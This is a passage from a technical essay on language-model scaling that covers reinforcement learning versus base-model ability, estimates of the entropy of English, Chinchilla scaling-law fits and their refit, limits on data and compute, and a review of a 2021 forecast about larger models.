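Duan found that the best predictor of which problems a new run would improve on was an earlier run on the same starting model. The two runs' gains had a correlation of 0.52 for the first model and 0.34 for the second, while the best signal from the starting model alone had correlations of 0.36 and 0.17 with the new run's gains. Gains on the two starting models had a correlation of only 0.25, so which problems RL improves depends on the model as well as on the problem's difficulty. These results are consistent with the chess law, which forecasts average scores. A developer may be able to forecast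 that a model will improve by 10 points without knowing which problems will account for the gain.

### Whether RL adds abilities or only sharpens them

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current RL methods do not create abilities from nothing. If they did, the base model would matter much less. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did clearly better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts.

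A model with many attempts can also reach a correct final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions that the models could still solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such questions it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result, and they conclude that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but lose some rarer ones.

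This is good evidence about the limits of those training runs, but the gains still matter, because a user rarely has 128 attempts and a way to recognise the right one. In most uses, a model that succeeds on the first try is much more useful than one that succeeds once in a hundred tries, even if the second could solve a few more problems.

Bansal and colleagues disagree with Yue and colleagues about what causes the narrowing. When they fine-tuned a base model on worked solutions and then applied RL, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, as Yue and colleagues would expect. When they applied RL directly to the base model, both rose substantially. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen the solutions during fine-tuning, which left little to discover through RL.

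That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. The number of attempts may account for part of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, whereas Yue and colleagues went up to 1,024, and an advantage at 32 attempts could disappear with more. Bansal and colleagues also started from much weaker models, which had more room to improve. One model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 2% to 18%. Duan cites other work that reports a wider range of solved problems after prolonged RL.

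The chess models allow a closer look, because Shen and colleagues could compute the probability of every legal move before and after RL. If RL only sharpened a model, each new probability would be the old one raised to some power α and rescaled:

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(\text{move}) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(\text{move})^{\alpha}$$

With α = 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely option gains probability, and the order never changes. For a 50-million-parameter model, the fitted powers were mostly above 1, so RL sharpened the distribution on average. But the powers varied widely between positions, and the formula accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the new log-probabilities.

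On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, two other changes became more common. Sometimes a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three, which sharpening can't do. In other cases, the model's top move was wrong and became more likely, while the correct move stayed unlikely. Together, these changes explain why RL raised first-attempt scores but barely changed the larger models' chance of success within 16 attempts.

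Both sides can cite the moves that become more probable as evidence. A move with a probability of 4% would turn up within 16 attempts about half the time, so Yue and colleagues would say the model could already find it. But a puzzle whose solution needs three such moves in a row would take about 15,600 attempts on average. Raising the probability of each move turns a solution that nobody would have seen into one that the model finds routinely. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts one allows the base model.

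Qu tries to settle the dispute by asking how often the base model produces complete solutions, and whether it can carry out each step when given the steps. If it can do both, RL mainly makes its successes more frequent. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs more training data first. If it can do the steps but almost never combines them, results differ between studies. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), as Qu describes it, taught models individual functions, withheld their combinations, and found that RL could teach the models to combine them. But in Qu's own experiments, with three small models on artificial tasks, models that performed every step reliably could fail to improve under RL if they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, enough to make a few complete solutions appear, RL could improve them.

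## The lowest possible loss and how close models can get

Steps two and three of the scaling argument concern a model whose loss has reached the entropy floor. No such model exists, so we have to infer what it could do from the definition of the floor.

### What a model at the floor could do

Any skill that changed what people wrote makes some tokens easier to predict. For example, medical knowledge helps predict the diagnosis in a report that has just listed a patient's symptoms. A model with no excess loss must therefore have the equivalent of every such skill. A problem is AI-complete if solving it would take general intelligence at about the human level. By this argument, predicting human text as well as possible is AI-complete.

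The argument covers only skills that left a trace in text. Predicting what people write about riding a bicycle doesn't require being able to balance on one.

In a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to choose two primes and multiply them. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product, and nobody knows a practical way to do that when the primes have hundreds of digits. Yudkowsky also mentions news stories and the results sections of scientific papers, whose writers already knew what had happened. So perfect prediction can require more skill than any of the writers had.

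### The writer's level and the limits of computation

Even so, a perfect predictor mostly continues a text about as well as its writer would, as in the example of the careless pupil's worksheet. If a user asks for a cure for a disease that has none, the model will write what people write on pages where that question appears, which might be speculation, a false cure or a statement that no cure exists. The network may need to be more capable than any single writer to predict them all, but its output will still look like theirs.

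Yudkowsky's list is an exception. Given a new product in the same format, a model with the lowest possible loss would give its prime factors, which no person could do. Such exceptions arise only where the writer knew the answer before writing the question, so they never include problems nobody has solved.

However, no real model could reach the floor on that list. The product fully determines the primes that follow it, so their true entropy given the product is close to zero. A model that can't factor the product incurs a loss of hundreds of nats on the first prime. The lowest possible loss for any predictor running on a real computer is therefore higher than the true entropy.

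Lists of large primes are too rare to affect the average loss, but the same problem appears in milder forms. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If a page multiplies two ten-digit numbers, the writer probably used a calculator, while the model has to give the first digit of the answer immediately. Nobody knows how much of the loss on ordinary text comes from cases like this. These cases weaken the AI-completeness argument, because it applies to a model at the lowest possible loss, and the loss that a practical model can't remove may come partly from the hardest reasoning in the text.

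### Measuring the entropy of English

In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess a text one character at a time, using only the 26 letters and the space. He recorded how many guesses they needed to get each character right.

Shannon's method gives a range for the entropy because the number of guesses doesn't show how confident the guesser was. Suppose a reader gets 80% of characters on the first guess, 10% on the second, 5% on the third and 5% on the fourth. The reader might be equally unsure every time, with four candidates at 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, which gives an entropy of 1.02 bits per character. Or the reader might be certain of 70% of the characters, unsure between two equally likely candidates on 10%, and unsure among four equally likely candidates on the other 20%. That produces the same record of guesses, but the entropy is only 0.5 bits per character.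 For contexts of 100 characters, Shannon's range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits. The lower figure also assumes that people guess in the best possible order. If they don't, the true entropy could be lower still.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets. A reader starts with one unit of money and divides all of it among the 27 symbols, and the share placed on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1. If that share is *b*, the reader's money is multiplied by 27*b*. After *n* characters, when the money has grown to $S_n$, the estimate is

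$$\log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

which equals the average of $-\log_2 b$. This is the same quantity as a language model's loss, measured in bits per character. Any mismatch between the bets and the true probabilities raises it, so it is an upper bound, but unlike Shannon's range it would converge on the true value if the bets were ideal. Cover and King's estimates ran from 1.25 to 1.35 bits. At 1.25 bits, a reader's money grows about elevenfold with each character.

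Computer methods gave higher figures for decades. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists 1.46 bits for the text-compression method in Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996), and 1.77 for a string-matching method that Kontoyiannis applied to a million characters by one author. The choice of text matters as much as the method. *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* used the same procedure to estimate about 1.7 bits per letter for Shakespeare and 1.25 for the LOB corpus.

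Language models now give much lower upper bounds on the entropy of English, and they suggest that English may not have a single lowest possible loss. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the loss of four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, changed as the models read more of a text. Shannon thought the entropy levelled off after about 100 characters. On web pages, the models' loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. On poetry, the loss was higher and did seem to level off.

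Part of the fall at long range came from models predicting a growing share of tokens with near certainty. Some of this could be memorisation, since web pages and Wikipedia may have been in the training data. Scheibner and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the difference between genres comes from the text itself. If the pattern is real, the lowest possible loss depends on how much earlier text a model can use, and is higher for a model with a short context.

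### People against models

In the 1990s, people were clearly better than machines at predicting text. Kontoyiannis asked why people were so much more efficient. Mahoney, who worked on text compression, argued from Shannon's results that the entropy of English was probably below 1.1 bits per character, which no language model had yet reached.

By 2022 models had apparently overtaken people at predicting text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reports that Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, had a loss of 0.667 bits per byte on ordinary web pages. That is about half of what Cover and King's readers achieved by betting, and slightly below Gwern's figure of 0.7 for people.

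This comparison is loose. The readers worked on a biography of Thomas Jefferson with no punctuation or capital letters, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of the test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's training data. People also find it hard to put accurate probabilities on 27 options at once. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) adds that players in Shannon's game aim for the best guess, whereas a language model estimates probabilities.

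Still, Chinchilla answered only 67.6% of MMLU's exam questions correctly, compared with 89.8% for human experts, even though it had roughly matched the human figure for loss. This wide gap is evidence against Gwern's idea that the loss remaining above the human figure consists of whatever the model still gets wrong about the world. A model can probably beat people at prediction by knowing far more names, phrases and formats than any one person while reasoning less well. Human performance at next-token prediction is therefore a poor guide to the loss at which human-level ability appears.

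### The Chinchilla calculation

To estimate how far models are from the floor, we can use the law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the losses of more than 400 models:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters (*N*) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (*D*),

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94$$

The loss is 0.25 nats per token above the fitted floor, and two thirds of that comes from the limited training data. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would need about a hundred times the compute, because training takes roughly 6*ND* operations for *N* parameters and *D* tokens. Its loss would be 1.81, or 0.12 above the floor. Each further hundredfold increase in compute would again halve the excess.

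The total loss falls by only 6% in that first step. The power law of Kaplan and colleagues, which had no floor, would predict a fall of about 21%. Better training recipes could speed up progress. Hoffmann and colleagues note that both exponents are below 0.5 and encourage developers to raise them. If both were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute would cut the excess loss to just under a third.

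To compare the fitted floor of 1.69 nats per token with the older estimates, we can convert it to bits per character. Dividing by 0.693 gives 2.44 bits per token, and tokens average four to five characters in the models that Scheibner and colleagues tested, so the floor is roughly 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character, at or slightly below the bottom of Shannon's range. This rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but DeepMind's training mixture also contained news, books and computer code, and the loss varies a great deal with the kind of text. Chinchilla scored 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub, 0.476 on legal opinions and 0.859 on posts from the forum Hacker News. A developer can therefore lower the floor by training on more code, without making the model any better.

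### A different floor from the same data

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the law. They read the losses of 240 models off the colours in one of the published charts and fitted the same formula:

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

The new floor is 0.12 nats higher than the original, about four times the new estimate's standard error of 0.03. The difference has two causes. Hoffmann's group rounded the constants in the published law, and rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before it found the best constants, as the group confirmed. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the new one implies about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating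 the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the practical advice on balancing parameters and data still holds despite these errors.

The two laws give quite different estimates of how much further loss can fall. The table uses the original, unrounded constants for the first law, and the figures in brackets are the excess over each law's floor.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss, original law | Loss, refit |
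|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.92 (0.23) | 1.97 (0.16) |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 (0.11) | 1.89 (0.07) |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 (0.06) | 1.85 (0.03) |

In the second row, the original law predicts a loss of 1.81, which is below the refit's floor of 1.8172. The two laws' predicted losses for Chinchilla differ by only 0.05, but their estimates of the compute needed to lower the loss further differ far more. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, reaching a loss of 1.85 takes about 12 times Chinchilla's compute under the original law and about 6,400 times under the refit.

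### Why extrapolation can't fix the floor

Both fits used models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on up to about 500 billion tokens. Under either law, the best of these models had a loss above 2.0, well above both floors. Over that range, a curve that falls slowly towards a low floor looks almost the same as one that falls faster towards a higher floor, so small errors in the data or the fitting can change which curve fits best.

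Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this ambiguity on four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed. They fitted the law to each set by the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They compared the curves out to 300 times the largest compute in the set. The compute that equally good fits implied for the same target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. The search may have missed more extreme fits, so the true ranges could be wider.

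Better curve-fitting software helps only partly. The standard method's error exceeded the smallest achievable error by between 2% and 180%, so some of the disagreement came from poor optimisation. But on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum but whose compute requirements differed by a factor of 75. Each real data point also comes from a single training run, and the standard method ignores random variation between runs.

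The formula itself is another source of doubt. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version in which the two shrinking terms are added and then raised to a further fitted power:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

When γ is 1, this formula is the Chinchilla law. When both forms were fitted to an L-shaped selection of runs from one data set, the Chinchilla form's error far outside the fitted range was about six times that of the new form. When they were fitted to the full set of runs, their errors there were nearly equal. A formula can therefore fit well where there is data and still give a misleading value for *E*. Curve fitting also can't separate true randomness from patterns that networks of this kind could never learn, since *E* includes the loss from both.

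### Data and compute

Training a model with a hundred times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens would leave an excess loss of 0.03 to 0.06 nats, depending on the scaling law, and would take 140 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's whole training corpus held roughly 2.4 trillion, judging by how many times training passed through each part of it, including 1.24 passes through its main web collection and 3.4 through Wikipedia. Developers have since collected much more text. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than the second row of the table requires.

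Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public human-written text totals about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The token count in the third row is about half of the central estimate. Another tenfold increase would require 1,400 trillion tokens, more than the top of the range.

An infinitely large model trained once on all 300 trillion tokens would have an excess of 0.03 nats under the original law and 0.01 under the refit. These figures assume that every token is as useful as those in DeepMind's mixture, but the last text collected is likely to be the worst. On the other hand, developers can train on the same text repeatedly, which the law doesn't cover, and they can add private or machine-written text, although text from a new source has its own floor.

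Compute becomes a problem at about the same point. The third row needs about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A million chips, each completing 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second (roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022), would finish in about 68 days. The next hundredfold step would take them nearly 19 years. Newer chips are several times faster, but that would offset only a small part of a hundredfold increase.

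So with this recipe and human-written text, developers could plausibly get within a few hundredths of a nat of the lowest possible loss. At an excess of 0.03 nats, the worst-case bound guarantees nothing about a skill that matters in fewer than 1.5% of contexts. Most specialised skills are that rare, although models may well learn many of them long before the loss is low enough to guarantee it.

### What developers disclose

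Outsiders can do this calculation only for models whose developers publish the inputs. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives the compute of its trial models only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and it does not disclose GPT-4's total compute, size or training data.

Meta has been more open about some of its models. It reports that Llama 3.2 1B has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. It also published the Llama 3 scaling runs, one of the four sets that Mlodozeniec and Frei reanalysed. Another set came from a 2026 project by Open Athena and the Marin community, whose report's title claims scaling laws that extrapolate 300 times past the fit. One good forecast at that distance would be useful evidence about the recipe behind it, but other curves that fitted the same runs equally well would have forecast wrongly.

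OLMo 2's training text is also public, so other researchers can check whether a low loss comes from memorised documents. Even with all of this information, nobody can find another model's excess loss by subtracting 1.69 from its published loss, because that floor is specific to DeepMind's tokenizer and mixture of text.

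## Whether the abilities that matter arrive at a reachable loss

Developers could plausibly bring the loss to within a few hundredths of a nat of its floor, but not much closer. Step four of the scaling argument holds that models gain enough ability before that point. nost disputed this by asking whether a noticeable gain takes one more order of magnitude of compute (ten times as much) or a hundred more orders of magnitude. If it takes a hundred, nobody will ever build a generally intelligent language model, because compute would have to grow by a factor of 10<sup>100</sup>, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

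### The last sliver of loss

The earlier figures allow a rough estimate of the compute needed to reach the last sliver of loss above the floor, where the important abilities lie in nost's worst case. The worst-case bound guarantees nothing about a skill that matters on one token in 100,000 until the excess loss drops below 0.00002 nats. Chinchilla's excess was about 0.25, and the excess roughly halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, so the number of orders of magnitude still needed is

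$$2 \times \log_2 \frac{0.25}{0.00002} \approx 27$$

The law that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted gives about 22 orders of magnitude. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, so an increase of 27 orders of magnitude would bring the total to about 10<sup>51</sup>. A million chips, each completing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would need around two trillion times the age of the universe to perform them. The training text would run to more than 10<sup>25</sup> tokens, while people have written perhaps 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> in public.

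Models can acquire skills before the bound guarantees them, as step four requires. Chinchilla answered two thirds of MMLU's exam questions with an excess loss 12,500 times too large for any such guarantee. The bound doesn't account for two ways a model can learn a rare skill early. A very large training set contains plenty of direct examples, even of rare skills. The skill may also share most of its parts with common text, as a proof shares its grammar, notation and use of "therefore" with many other documents. The abilities models are most likely to learn last are those with few direct examples and little in common with other text.

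General intelligence doesn't sound like such an ability. A general skill is useful in many contexts, so *f*, the share of tokens on which it helps, should be large. The best reply on nost's behalf is that *g*, the reduction in loss on each of those tokens, could be tiny, because a memorised phrase or a good guess at the style may predict the next word almost as well as careful thought does. A skill that helped on a tenth of all tokens but reduced the loss on each by only 0.0002 nats would lower the average loss by 0.00002 nats.

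### The pancake

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, offer a geometric picture in which this could happen. They treat the contexts that a network must distinguish as points on a surface, the data manifold, whose dimension, *d*, is roughly the number of independent features that matter for the prediction. The network divides the surface into small cells and makes a simple approximation in each.

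If the cells have side *s*, covering the surface takes about $s^{-d}$ of them, and the number of parameters *N* grows in proportion. A straight-line approximation within a cell is wrong by about $s^2$, and the excess loss grows with the square of that error:

$$\text{excess loss} \propto s^4 \propto N^{-4/d}$$

Halving the width of the cells takes $2^d$ times the parameters, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With many dimensions, progress is slow but continues over a huge range of sizes, which is how Sharma and Kaplan explain why scaling curves stay straight for so long. Their formula for the exponent, 4/*d*, worked well on artificial tasks but fits language only loosely. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured implies about 53 dimensions, while direct measurements inside GPT-type models gave at least 90. The theory allows this because it treats 4/*d* as a minimum for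 the exponent.

Sharma and Kaplan then listed reasons why a power law might end. A model can run out of data or reach the entropy of the text. The surface may also be wide in some directions and very thin in others. While the cells are larger than the surface's thickness, the network can treat it as flat. Once the cells are smaller than that, the network has to divide the thin directions too, and progress slows.

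As an invented example, suppose the pancake has 53 wide dimensions and 53 thin ones. Halving the excess loss takes about 10,000 times the parameters while the model is too small to resolve the thin dimensions, and about 95 million times once it can. nost planned but never wrote a section on the idea that the thin dimensions might encode many of the high-level abilities that matter for general intelligence.

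Nobody has shown that text has this pancake shape. Sharma and Kaplan ran experiments only on the simpler case of noise in the data. The shape would also be hard to recognise from a loss curve, because a curve that slows on reaching the thin directions looks much like one that is flattening out at its floor, *E*. A developer who fitted the usual law would count the loss from the thin directions as part of *E* and conclude that little remained to learn.

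### Gwern's answer

Gwern once had similar doubts. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern calls the argument from perfect prediction logically impeccable but never found it convincing, because many methods solve intelligence in theory but need computers larger than the universe. Gwern thought that learning the subtle patterns might take more text than exists, or that models might spend all their capacity on memorising facts or need a hundred orders of magnitude more compute.

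GPT-3 convinced Gwern that some important abilities appear at a loss people can reach. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. It was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and its training used about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. But Gwern admitted not knowing of anyone who had predicted the loss at which these abilities would appear, or who could say what the next reduction in loss would bring.

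By Gwern's own figures, such abilities have little effect on the loss. Forgetting that a character in a story has died raises a model's loss by less than 0.0001 bits per character of text, or about 0.0003 nats per token. Training with 100 times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by about 0.12 nats per token, equivalent to about 400 abilities of that size. How many a model would gain depends on how much of that reduction comes from better prediction of facts, names and style instead.

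nost doubted that GPT-3 was proof of anything so important. On their account, most of the advance had come with the smallest of the new models, and further scaling mainly made existing strengths more reliable. They also distrusted people's impressions. Someone whose first encounter with a language model was GPT-3 would be amazed by many things that GPT-2 could already do, and would credit them to GPT-3's size.

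Du and colleagues found that scores on exam questions stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, so in this case scale did more than strengthen an ability that smaller models had already shown. Fine-tuning might have revealed some ability in models whose loss was above the threshold, but Du and colleagues didn't test for this.

### Images near the floor

Models can almost reach the loss floor on small images, so researchers can study what happens near it. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to predict thumbnails of web photographs one colour value at a time. They fitted a floor and a power law for each image size. The table compares GPT-3's total compute with the compute needed to come within one nat per image of the floor.

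| Thumbnail, in pixels | Fitted floor, nats per image | Compute to come within 1 nat, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 602 | about half |
| 16 × 16 | 2,026 | 5 million times |
| 32 × 32 | 6,806 | 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> times |

Models of about a billion parameters came within a few nats of the lowest possible loss on the smallest thumbnails. Increasing the resolution from 8 pixels a side to 32 adds 23 orders of magnitude to the compute needed for near-perfect prediction. The answer to nost's question about whether it takes one more order of magnitude of compute or a hundred therefore depends heavily on resolution, even for the same photographs.

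Useful features came much sooner. Henighan and colleagues replaced the part of the 32-pixel image models that predicts colour values with a simple classifier, then fine-tuned the models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The classification loss kept falling as a power law in model size, even where the prediction loss had begun to level off. By their fitted law for the prediction loss, going from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers it by only about 2%, from 2.41 to 2.36 nats per token. The researchers suggest that much of an image's meaning may lie in the "last few bits".

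This is good evidence that ability can keep improving as the loss curve flattens. It also gives nost's worry some support, since a small reduction in loss came with a lot of useful structure, though for images that reduction was achievable. The experiment provides little evidence about an ability that is missing until the very end, because classification improved steadily with model size. It also tested only one skill, image classification, and used labelled examples to bring it out.

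Henighan and colleagues also trained models on computer-generated mathematics questions up to a set difficulty, then tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better on the harder questions, but only by as much as their better results on questions of familiar difficulty predicted. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss score alike, and it means that developers can't count on scale to bring gains that the loss doesn't reflect.

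### Small gains over many steps

If janus's calculation about long tasks is right, step four doesn't require any new ability to appear at a particular loss, because small gains in reliability are enough. When each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *r* and any failure ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability $r^n$, and the task length at which half of attempts succeed is $\ln 2 / (-\ln r)$.

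| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Length of task done half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes tasks about ten times longer feasible. janus reported something like this in experiments where larger models were dramatically better at solving mathematics problems in several steps, while their single-step accuracy rose more smoothly.

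Gwern's experience with poetry, which nost quotes, fits the pattern. Gwern read roughly a hundred GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing, and about five GPT-3 poems. If a poem has 100 tokens and any of them can spoil it, reliability per token rose only from 95.5% to 98.4%.

nost had not considered the argument before and granted part of it. Ordinary prose improves smoothly not only because an odd word is seldom fatal, they replied, but also because even small models choose an acceptable word nearly every time and are already past the steep part of the table. But nost accepted that any task made of many steps must pass through the steep part at some scale. They suggested that arithmetic may have arrived suddenly in GPT-3 for this reason, if the network's layers carry out a calculation one step after another.

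The argument makes step four more plausible, but reliability would still take a lot of compute. If the error rate fell in proportion to the excess loss, cutting it to a tenth would take more than four million times the compute. Correcting mistakes would take much less. A model that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. janus noted that GPT-3 treated its own mistakes as given unless the prompt offered a way to undo them, because each token it wrote became part of the text to be continued.

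### Turning loss into a forecast

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to forecast when loss would be low enough for general capability, without predicting when each skill would arrive. They assume that if nobody can tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model is at least as competent as that person. They then ask how much text a judge must read to tell the two apart.

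The excess loss *e* answers this for an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities. Each token of human text moves the judge's log odds towards "human" by *e* nats on average, because the excess loss is the average log ratio between the true probabilities and the model's. Starting from even odds, 90% confidence requires log odds of ln 9, or 2.2. The judge reaches the wrong verdict one time in ten, so the average at the end is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76. People use only part of the evidence in a text, and Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor *s*:

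$$k \approx \frac{1.76\, s}{e}$$

An ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to recognise Chinchilla's writing, and a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 350. The next table gives the estimated compute for a model that could keep up the imitation for 10,000 tokens, based on Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters.

| Slowdown of the judge | Excess loss needed | Training compute, in operations |
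|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0018 | about 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| 50 | 0.0088 | about 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| 250 | 0.044 | about 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

Barnett and Besiroglu put the slowdown between about 10 and 290, with a 15% chance on either side. The slowdown hasn't been measured, and their estimate varies by about ten orders of magnitude across that range. They describe the result as a soft upper bound, since a program can play excellent Go without playing like a person. Their estimates also gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, and they had to correct for this because no such system had appeared.

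In May 2023 Epoch AI published the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online version of its Direct Approach that adds assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default settings gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model carries a warning that its outputs are not its authors' overall views.

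Participants in a forecasting tournament had estimated some of the same inputs. With inputs from superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. With inputs from the experts, the model gave 65%, while the experts' direct estimate was 16%. Many of these people evidently didn't believe the link between inputs and outcome that the model assumes, although forecasters also often answer inconsistently when asked the same question in different ways.

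A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post about the method, pointed out that the fitted floor is specific to one architecture, training method and collection of text, and may not match the entropy of human writing. A loss of 1.85 is 0.16 above the floor in the original Chinchilla law but only 0.03 above it in the refit. A judge with a slowdown of 50 would therefore need about 550 tokens under the original law and about 2,700 under the refit.

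Another problem is that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts human text, while a judge reads what the model writes. Suppose a model matches human writing perfectly except that one token in a thousand is something no person would put there. Its excess loss is only 0.001, so the formula predicts that a judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 88,000 tokens. An ordinary reader would notice something wrong after about a thousand. nost described errors of this kind in GPT-3, such as a plot summary in which Dumbledore dies and turns up alive, and the text then turns into a cheerful film review. In their experience, larger models wrote for longer before making such an error, but the errors were just as absurd.

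### The 2021 forecast

nost predicted that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". The forecast contained several separate claims, which have fared differently.

| Claim in 2021 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger models will automate the routine language tasks that GPT-3 could almost do | Largely right about what models can do |
| They won't be smart in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, is not | Wrong about the systems people now use |
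| They will sound more like abstract reasoners, but little will come of it | Wrong about the systems people now use |
| They may become parts of a generally intelligent system one day | Still open |

The third claim was the boldest and is the most clearly wrong. The strongest systems of 2026 can prove new theorems, find unknown security flaws and write large programs, and it is hard to call these results banal. Text that only sounds like reasoning doesn't pass a proof checker, and an exploit that only looks plausible doesn't break into a computer.

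However, nost was forecasting what scaling alone would do, and developers also choose training text to suit the tasks they care about, run reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and let models reason at length before answering. So the forecast's failure for language models as products doesn't prove that it was wrong about base models.

Some evidence does suggest that pretraining produces abilities that matter. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, since the base model did about as well as the post-trained one on multiple-choice questions. When Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem, the results also suggested that base models could already reach many of the solutions that reinforcement learning brings out. Neither result fits the idea that scale adds nothing fundamentally new to what GPT-2 had.

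Post-training and written reasoning account for much of the rest, but their share can't be given as a single number because the contributions multiply. In the chess experiments, cutting the pretraining loss from 0.50 to 0.45 without reinforcement learning raised the score by 7 points, and adding reinforcement learning at a loss of 0.50 raised it by 14. Doing both raised it by 33 points, 12 more than the sum of the separate gains.

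nost did anticipate part of this. In reply to janus, they described their own thinking as a game between a "babbler" that produces fluent drafts and a critic that rejects most of them, and suspected that language models would reason well only inside some larger procedure of that kind. Reasoning models do write drafts, check them and go back, and reinforcement learning made the habit far more effective. But one network plays both roles, whereas nost had expected the critic to sit outside the language model.

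Nobody outside the leading companies can divide the credit for the strongest systems more exactly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, because the developers don't generally publish pretraining losses or release the base models. Even published losses might not be enough, because a change in training text can raise the gain from reinforcement learning, as it did for Bansal and colleagues, without necessarily lowering the loss on ordinary web pages. A cleaner test would be to train a series of base models, from GPT-2's size upwards, on one fixed mixture of text, publish their losses and give each the same reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues did this for chess, but for language they tested only one model size.
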